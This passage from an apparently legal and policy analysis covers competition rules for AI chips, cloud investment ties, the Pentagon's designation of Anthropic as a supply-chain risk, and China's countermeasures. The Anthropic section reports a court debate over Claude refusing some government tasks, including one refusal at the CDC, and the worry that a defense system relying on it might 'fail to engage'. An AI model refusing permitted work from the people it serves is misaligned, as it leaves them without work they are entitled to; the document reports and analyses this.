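Lawyers disagree about how far the new guidelines go. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) finds that they partly retreat from a 2024 draft, which would have presumed harm from five kinds of conduct. Skadden's *New EU Dominance Guidelines Target Rebates, Self-Preferencing And Digital Platforms* (2026) criticizes them for moving away from the principle that the law should protect only competitors as efficient as the leader. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the Commission keeps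 too much discretion to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. The Intel case supports the Commission on one point, because cost comparisons took up much of a dispute that lasted 15 years after the fine. But the Commission lost on the rebates because it had made the comparison badly, and that does not justify giving it more discretion.

### Whether exclusion pays

Economists disagree about why a company would pay for exclusivity. One explanation is the theory of raising rivals' costs, which Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out in 1983. A leading company can tie up enough customers to leave a competitor with small, expensive production runs. It doesn't have to sell at a loss or drive the competitor out of business. If a chip costs $1 billion to design, the design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip when the company sells a million, but $4,000 when it sells 250,000. The competitor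 then has to charge more, which lets the leader raise its own prices.

Robert Bork and others of the Chicago school, which was generally skeptical of antitrust intervention, replied that customers would demand more compensation for signing an exclusive contract than the leader could profitably pay. Suppose a chip costs 40 to make, and a customer would buy 60 chips at a price of 40 but only 30 at a price of 70, with demand falling steadily in between. If an exclusive contract keeps out a competitor and lets the leader charge 70 instead of 40, the leader earns 900 from that customer. The customer loses 1,350, of which 900 is higher payments and 450 is the net benefit it would have gotten from the chips it no longer buys. The leader's gain is too small to cover that loss. On this view, a customer that does sign must be getting something else of value, such as a secure supply or better service.

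Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley answered in 1991 that this reasoning applies to only one customer at a time. Suppose there are ten such customers and a competitor needs six of them to cover its fixed costs. The leader only has to sign five. Paying each of them the full 1,350 costs 6,750, and the leader then earns 900 from each of the ten, or 9,000. It may be able to pay much less, since a customer who expects five others to sign gains nothing by refusing. In its guidelines, the Commission recognizes this problem in markets with many small buyers.

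The Chicago objection therefore holds for a single buyer but fails when a competitor needs many buyers at once. That reply to the objection applies better to small cloud companies than to the largest buyers of AI chips, which can give a new supplier enough business on their own. NDTV reports that AMD has billion-dollar deals with several AI laboratories and cloud operators, and that Google designs its own processors with Broadcom, so Nvidia clearly hasn't closed the market to everyone else. But AMD might have sold more if buyers had not feared losing their place in Nvidia's queue.

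### Clouds that invest in their customers

AI developers can also become tied to a supplier by taking its money. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to shares or revenue and, in some cases, a degree of control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud services. The staff worried that such terms would make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for other companies to get computing power. They also worried that the terms would give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The staff did not find that any of the partnerships broke the law.

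A spending commitment works somewhat like the 70 chips in the rebate example. If a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that promises to spend $3 billion of it on the investor's services, another cloud company can't compete for that $3 billion, however low its price. The developer may still benefit, since it might not have found $4 billion anywhere else.

Microsoft's terms with OpenAI have loosened since then. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but a few days after the FTC report, the companies replaced exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to supply that capacity. Such a right can still discourage other bidders. A competitor may spend months preparing a good offer only for Microsoft to match it, and may win only when Microsoft thinks the price is too low.

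Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI could still offer outside developers access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud. The companies ended that restriction too in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, though they normally appear on Microsoft's first. The spending commitment is still large enough to keep much of OpenAI's business with Microsoft for years.

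Nvidia has also invested in customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and its financing for neoclouds that buy its chips has exposed it to the risk of an antitrust suit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for both chips and money may avoid AMD even if no contract requires it to, in which case investigators would find no exclusivity clause.

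## Ties to a domestic company: the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

US investigators are examining whether Nvidia penalizes customers who buy from its competitors. The Defense Department openly used its buying power to isolate a supplier in February 2026, when it told its contractors to stop doing business with the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Five months before the order to contractors, Anthropic had itself cut off Chinese-owned customers on security grounds.

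### Section 889 and Huawei's lawsuit

The model for such measures is section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act, which Congress aimed mainly at Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. One part stops federal agencies from buying the equipment. Another, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to its government work. An American bootmaker could lose its army contract because its office network runs on Huawei routers. Private customers that want federal business therefore have a reason to stop using Huawei's equipment.

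Huawei argued in a Texas federal court that section 889 was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. Judge Amos Mazzant rejected the claim in *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States* (2020), finding that the law named Huawei but did not punish it. Huawei could still sell to everyone in the country who didn't need federal contracts, so its burden did not resemble historical punishments such as banishment. Congress also had a legitimate aim, protecting government networks from spying, and didn't have to choose the narrowest way to achieve it. Some members of Congress had made hostile remarks about Huawei, but Mazzant found too little evidence that Congress as a whole meant to punish it.

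Anthropic could not easily make the same argument, because courts generally apply the ban on bills of attainder only to legislatures, and executive officials excluded Anthropic. But officials need legal authority to act, and the Constitution forbids them to punish speech or to take away legal rights without a fair process.

### The two restrictions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but they had always excluded the two disputed uses. In the fall of 2025, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief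 executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The department did not want a private company to decide which lawful operations its software would support. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer defending a ship against a missile could not wait for an answer. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection, but officials had some reason to wonder what it would allow in future operations.

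On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He said that if the company refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

### What officials ordered and what the law allowed

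On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some of them up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his order would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military and is a major investor in Anthropic, to give up either those sales or its investment. Section 889 doesn't go that far, because it penalizes companies for using Huawei's equipment but not for selling to Huawei. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order.

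The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 is a defense procurement law, and section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately because disputes over section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the two statutes' definitions.

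| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect on Anthropic | No supplying the department's national security systems | No Anthropic products in the department's systems or in contractors' work for it |
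| Court ruling | California court struck it down, 27 August | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 25 September |

Neither designation stopped contractors from using Claude in unrelated business. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that, under section 3252, a contractor could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system. The section 4713 order is stricter on this point.

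### How contractors responded

Many agencies and companies acted before the legal details were clear. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced the same day that it was suspending Claude on its AI platform. Defense contractors began reviewing whether they could do without Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

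The cloud companies that sell Claude also had a lot to lose. Four trade associations whose members include Amazon and Google supported Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 26 March, the California court suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the D.C. Circuit described Anthropic's likely losses as "relatively contained" and was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

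Contractors across the defense industry have since been asked to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. The ban covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract", but National Law Review asks whether that includes a human resources tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. Some contractors may stop using Claude entirely to be safe, much as exporters under the Affiliates Rule dropped customers whose ownership they couldn't establish.

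### The California ruling on retaliation

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

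Officials had supplied much of the evidence themselves. In his order, issued the day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his four-page memo, the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". These hostile words came from the officials who made the decisions, in the orders themselves, whereas the remarks in the Huawei case came from individual legislators and were weak evidence of why Congress had passed a law.

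The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin also ruled that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the government had no specific reason to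 suspect Anthropic.

The department had also skipped required steps. It never explained to Congress why milder measures would not work. Its own rules require a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Lin's ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude.

Government agencies, meanwhile, were adopting Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) calls this an "awkward needle to thread", and Lin considered it inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. It is more consistent with a fear of refusals, because an agency could sensibly use Mythos to look for flaws in its software and still not want a missile defense to depend on an Anthropic model.

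### The appeals court's 2–1 decision

Less than a month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, within the meaning of the statute, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic does so "with noble intentions". On his reading, section 4713 applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably reach a different result under section 3252, because the word "adversary" implies hostility.

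The majority also thought the department had a practical reason to worry, because Claude had refused some tasks from government users and the disagreement about the military operation had left officials unsure when it would work. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved the problems with refusals. The only refusal in Lin's account occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security agencies.

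The two courts disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its limits on military use. Lin found that the limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If so, Claude will carry out an order the contract forbids, and Anthropic can only complain afterward. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce the limits through training, in which case Claude may refuse when a commander needs it. The department can look for such refusals before it installs a model, but it can't test every situation.

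On the speech question, the majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term. The department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin had inferred from the same negotiations that officials wanted to punish Anthropic in public and then quietly make a deal. The majority's explanation is plausible for a ban on Claude in the department's own work, which was the only measure the majority had to judge. It wouldn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop a company that cleans military offices from using Claude to write its advertisements.

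The majority ruled that Anthropic had no right to a hearing before the ban, because the department had a legitimate need to act quickly. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the formal determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. In August, the same appeals court had held that Hesai, a Chinese company, should have had notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon labeled it a Chinese military company. An emergency could justify treating Anthropic differently, but the department's claim of urgency is weaker because it had given itself 180 days to remove Claude.

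Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must give in to the secretary or risk being designated a national security threat. National Law Review adds that the ruling could cover a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

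The statute also requires the secretary to find that a ban is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" without reviewing which uses of Claude were risky, so the second requirement may not restrain a future secretary much.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending then. For now, contractors have to comply with the ban, and National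 Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises them to look for indirect uses of Claude as well.

### When a supplier limits its own product

The concern about Huawei is that the Chinese government could make it spy on its customers or disable their networks. Huawei would deny this whether or not it was true, so its denials are weak evidence, and a government has good reason to judge it by its home country. Anthropic, by contrast, told the department in advance what it would not permit, and a buyer can plan around a limit it knows about. If the army knows that a truck can't exceed 90 kilometers an hour, it can buy a faster one for the jobs that need it without declaring the truck's maker a threat to national security.

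The government's best reply is that an AI model's limits are harder to know than a truck's. "Mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary. An analyst who searches phone records for a foreign agent's American contacts may consider this ordinary intelligence work, while Anthropic may consider it mass surveillance. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Lawfare, which found serious legal problems with the designation, agrees that Claude raises "concerning vendor reliability issues".

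A supplier's control over future versions is a weaker reason for a ban. The Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so it can keep the old one if the new one refuses too many requests. Anthropic could also decline to supply better versions, but so could any company whose contract has ended.

The department can deal with the uncertainty by keeping Claude out of systems where a refusal could lead to deaths. Canceling its own contract with Anthropic would not be enough, because other contractors may build Claude into products they sell to the department. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict large subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and Claude might count as one, so the department may have needed additional power over its contractors. Congress could let the department exclude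 a product because it can't accept the supplier's restrictions, without finding that the supplier is a security risk. Contractors would face the same ban in their military work, but Anthropic's other customers would have less reason to worry about dealing with the company.

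## China's own conditions on ties to foreign firms

China sets similar conditions, several of them borrowed from American rules. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) announced rare-earth controls with their own 50 percent test. China has since adopted regulations under which it could punish a foreign company for obeying American export controls.

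### Rare earths and China's 50 percent test

China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into strong magnets and some of the thin films inside chips. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) was meant to extend China's control over these metals to goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed the ministry's permit to ship certain magnets, film materials and components between two countries outside China if listed metals from China made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The notice also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. CM Trade Law (2025) describes these provisions as China's versions of the American rules on minimum content and foreign direct products.

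If a Japanese company sold a German factory a $2,000 motor whose magnets contained $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium, the motor would reach the 0.1 percent threshold and the company would need a permit from Beijing. The company would also have to give the factory a declaration stating the percentage, and the factory would have to do the same if it resold the motor. Under the usual American threshold of 25 percent, the same motor would need more than $500 of controlled American content to be subject to BIS controls.

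MOFCOM planned to refuse permits, in principle, for foreign military users, companies on its control and watch lists, and subsidiaries in which such a company held at least half the shares. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* calls this a Chinese "Affiliates Rule". It is simpler than the American rule, under which BIS adds up the stakes of unrelated listed owners. The Chinese notice mentions only the share held by a parent company, so a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another would apparently not be covered. The Chinese test also applied only to the rare-earth items in the notice.

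The notice treated advanced chips separately. MOFCOM would decide case by case on materials for developing or producing logic chips of the 14-nanometer generation or newer, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the machines that make either. It would do the same for AI research with potential military uses. All the leading AI chips are newer than the 14-nanometer generation, so under this notice MOFCOM could have influenced whether TSMC got the materials to make Nvidia's chips. BIS controls who may receive those chips once they are finished.

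The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but MOFCOM suspended the notice and five others on 7 November, after the trade truce (Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025)). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now runs to 10 January 2027, as does the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

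China kept other controls in place. Since April 2025 exporters have needed licenses for seven rare earths. A separate ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, but ordinary licensing continues, as does a ban on exports to the American military, according to the analyst Bonnie Glaser, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing can therefore slow shipments by delaying license decisions, without ending the truce. American officials have complained that magnets are arriving more slowly than they expected, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

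### Punishing companies that cut off Chinese partners

MOFCOM created the Unreliable Entity List in 2020. The ministry can list a foreign company that breaks off normal dealings with Chinese companies or discriminates against them. It can then restrict the company's trade with China, its investment there and its employees' entry.

In February 2025, after a boycott investigation, the ministry listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, for avoiding cotton from Xinjiang. American law presumes that goods from that region involve forced labor and bars their import unless the importer can prove otherwise, so PVH had a strong legal reason to avoid the cotton in clothes for American shops. It might have satisfied both governments by using Xinjiang cotton only in clothes for other markets, but it would have needed two separate supply chains and would have had to convince American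 customs officers that they never mixed.

A company can also be put on the list without having cut off business with anyone. On the day of the rare-earth notice, MOFCOM listed TechInsights, the Canadian research firm that had found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei processor, and barred Chinese organizations from doing business with it or sending it information.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to implement foreign governments' discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organizations, or to help do so, and allows anyone harmed to sue in a Chinese court. The State Council, China's cabinet, strengthened the law in March 2025. Trivium China's *State Council bolsters anti-sanctions law* notes that the government can seize assets, including cash and intellectual property, from foreigners who assist or support acts that endanger China's interests.

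Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) points out that China has used both instruments relatively rarely, which makes the risk to any one company hard to estimate. A company considering dropping a Chinese customer can't tell whether China would punish it, as it did PVH, or take no action, as with many other companies that left. This uncertainty probably deters some companies that a more predictable rule would not affect.

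### The decrees of 2026

In April 2026 the State Council published two decrees that widen these powers. Article 15 of one of them, Decree 834 on supply chains, lets officials investigate foreigners who interrupt normal transactions with Chinese parties "in violation of normal market transaction principles", or who cause or threaten substantial damage to China's supply chains. According to Debevoise, China could use it against companies that refuse to sell to Chinese customers because of foreign export controls. *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026), from the Chinese legal commentary CTILS, adds that officials don't have to prove hostile intent.

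Decree 835 concerns foreign laws that apply outside the country that made them. Under the text in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), officials are to consider whether a foreign measure breaks international law, whether the conduct it covers has an appropriate connection to the foreign country, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens. Once the Justice Ministry has found a measure improper, no organization or individual may carry it out or help carry it out. Foreigners who do can be put on a new Malicious Entity List and face frozen assets and trade bans, and the penalties can extend to companies they control. Debevoise thinks this reaches further than a 50 percent test, though the decree doesn't define control. The list also covers people who "promote" such measures, which could include lobbyists.

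China has begun to use these powers. The Justice Ministry made its first finding on 15 May 2026, against a European Commission investigation into subsidies (Linklaters (2026)), and a second in August. Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026) reports that the companies under investigation were a maker of security equipment and an e-commerce group. In August, China also sanctioned several American businesses for supporting foreign measures. Some of these businesses carry out due diligence and certification.

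MOFCOM has a separate power under its 2021 blocking rules to forbid compliance with foreign measures that improperly restrict dealings between Chinese companies and third countries. It issued its first such order on 2 May 2026, against American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil. The Remote Access Rule closely matches the kind of measure the blocking rules cover, because it restricts what a Malaysian data center may sell to a Chinese company.

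### Foreign chips inside China

China also limits what its own companies may buy. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the rest case by case. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reported that Beijing had also barred its largest technology companies from acquiring Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent a few years earlier to almost nothing, though American export controls account for much of the decline.

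China's rule for state-funded projects resembles section 889, the American law on Huawei's equipment, because both make public money conditional on excluding a rival country's products. Section 889 restricts private business more, since it also covers systems a contractor uses outside its government work.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that, when the US government decided to allow sales of the H200, one proposal Chinese officials considered would have required H200 buyers to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips too. This would have let Chinese AI developers keep training on the best chips they could get while guaranteeing sales for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers.

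### The promises Nvidia made for Mellanox

Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, in 2020 for about $7 billion. China's antitrust regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, approved the purchase on several conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying its graphics processors and Mellanox's equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and it could not force customers to buy them together.

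Two years later, BIS barred Nvidia from selling its best processors to China. The Chinese regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after the United States had tightened its chip controls again. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antitrust law and the conditions, but did not say what Nvidia had done.

If Nvidia's offense was forcing customers to buy its products in bundles, it could have obeyed both governments, and the case would be ordinary. If its offense was failing to supply chips that BIS had forbidden it to sell, it had no lawful way to comply. The timing of both announcements, the second during trade talks, suggests that bargaining mattered at least as much as competition. The behavior of other Chinese officials suggests the same. Within weeks of the preliminary finding, they were telling companies not to buy Nvidia's chips,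 which makes it hard for China to complain that Nvidia withheld chips from those companies.

### Manus and the limits of moving abroad

Manus makes AI software that carries out tasks such as research and coding on its own. The company began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and outbound investment. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

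Manus had left China if judged by its headquarters, but Chinese officials probably gave more weight to where its founders had built the technology, which a company can't change by moving. Washington restricts Chinese founders' access to chips while their company has a Chinese parent, but Beijing can stop them from selling it to an American one.

China has since written broader rules for such cases. Decree 837, in effect since July 2026, restricts transfers of capital, technology, data and technical staff out of the country (Stan 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). Decree 841 lets officials stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have violated export control or technology transfer rules. An acquirer may therefore be unable to count on getting a company's engineers even if it owns the company.

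### Beijing's answers to the American chip rules

In May 2025, after the US Commerce Department softened its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said the guidance was still discriminatory and complained that Washington was interfering in Chinese companies' use of Chinese chips in China (Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025)). The complaint has some force, because the case for applying American export law is stronger for a chip being shipped to China than for a Chinese chip that a Chinese company uses at home. On 21 May the ministry went further and warned that anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped to, might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

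The Remote Access Rule threatened a larger source of computing power, rented foreign data centers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that these would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times. The day after BIS announced the rule, MOFCOM promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

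A week later, however, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and the other minerals. On 30 November it did impose worldwide export controls on certain advanced robots, citing national security, but The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports no official link to the chip rule. Xi Jinping had a truce to protect, and Chinese chipmakers stood to gain from the rule. Shares in SMIC rose as much as 9 percent on the news.

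### What China copied and what it added

Also on 30 November, three US government bodies warned American companies about six Chinese decrees issued in 2026, including 834 and 835. Another of the six lets the state license a protected chip design without its owner's consent in a national emergency. In their advisory, which Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026) closely follows, the US bodies argue that the decrees are not routine changes and that companies could face penalties for obeying American law or for trying to rely less on Chinese suppliers.

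MOFCOM replied the next day that its laws are defensive, target no particular country and draw on other countries' legislation (Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026)). The claim about other countries' legislation is largely true. China's content threshold, technology rule and 50 percent test all follow earlier American rules. The European Union forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and the United States has long forbidden American companies to join some foreign boycotts, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. In June 2026, after Washington had added companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", MOFCOM restricted exports to 10 American entities, and China took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement (MOFCOM (2026)).

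The ministry's assurance that law-abiding companies have nothing to worry about is much weaker, because it doesn't help a company whose own government forbids what Chinese law demands. The ministry also cited a survey in which 95 percent of American companies called their Chinese operations important to their competitiveness. That importance explains both why the companies stay and why a threat to exclude them works.

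The main difference is that China states its demands less clearly than the United States does. A data center can check whether it has crossed the American threshold by multiplying the number of chips it rents out by their TPP, but no calculation will show whether it has broken China's "normal market transaction principles". American rules can be vague too, as when BIS told G42 to become a "U.S. company", but Chinese officials have more room to decide afterward what counted as an offense.

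### One data center under two sets of rules

Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor owns 1,000 B300 chips and rents 400 of them to a software company in Hangzhou until 2028. The rented chips total 21.6 million TPP, above the American threshold of 12 million. If the Malaysian company was already providing this service when the rule took effect, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

| | United States | China |
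|---|---|---|
| What the operator has to do | Get a license or cut the rental to 222 chips; check who owns and controls its customers | Avoid breaking off normal dealings with Chinese companies; not carry out a foreign measure that China has formally blocked |
| What it risks | Losing future chip supplies; a place on the Entity List | Bans on trade with China, frozen assets, entry bans, a lawsuit by the customer |
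| Who can get an exception | Any applicant, if BIS agrees | Chinese citizens and organizations only |

The operator can obey both governments if BIS grants the license, because the Hangzhou company then keeps its chips. If BIS refuses, the operator has to take back at least 178 of them. Taking them back would not automatically break Chinese law today, because the blocking orders and findings China has announced concern oil sanctions and European subsidy investigations, not the Remote Access Rule. But Article 15 of Decree 834 applies even without such a finding.

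How the operator ends the rental could then matter a great deal. CTILS suggests officials would look at whether the contract allowed it, whether the customer had time to adjust, and whether the operator had singled out Chinese companies. An operator that let the contract expire in 2028 would be fairly safe in China, but the American deadline comes much sooner. Debevoise advises companies to rewrite termination clauses that mention foreign sanctions. A neutral clause would give the operator a better defense, but Chinese officials could easily guess why it had used the clause three months after the American rule.

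The American questions about ownership create a second problem, because the operator has to find out who controls the Hangzhou company and share enough with its chip supplier to satisfy BIS. Decree 834 penalizes gathering supply-chain information inside China in ways that break Chinese law, and China's Data Security Law bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement without approval. CTILS knows of no public case in which China has punished a company for routine answers to a foreign business partner. But if the customer's lawyers advise it not to answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they need.

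If China formally blocked the Remote Access Rule and BIS refused a license, the operator could not obey both governments. It could not get a waiver under Chinese law, although Debevoise notes that a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary could apply for one. Most operators in Johor would probably obey Washington, because they can replace a Chinese tenant at some cost but can't replace Nvidia. An operator that has factories in China or buys its cooling and power equipment there would have a much harder choice.

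## What the law allows governments to do

When the US government cuts off a company's access to chips because of its ties to rivals, the company's chances of challenging the decision in court depend heavily on which department made it.

### Challenging an export control

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires US agencies to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and wait before enforcing the rule. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down because it is arbitrary, breaks another law or lacks evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export controls from most of the APA's requirements, including those on rulemaking, hearings and court review.

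BIS can therefore put a rule into effect before considering public comments. It did not ask for comments on the Remote Access Rule until the rule took effect. When it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in November 2026, it relied on the exemption and did not consider the comments it had already received, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

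Congress kept the right to a formal hearing for companies that BIS wants to fine. A company accused of one illegal shipment therefore has more procedural protection than a company that BIS puts on the Entity List, even if the listing costs far more than the fine would.

*Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022) is the leading case on what a listed company can still argue. The Commerce Department had listed Changji, a spinning mill in Xinjiang, for using forced labor, which the company denied. The exemption prevented Changji from bringing an ordinary APA claim, so it argued that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, because the statute's provision on the list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism but not to human rights.

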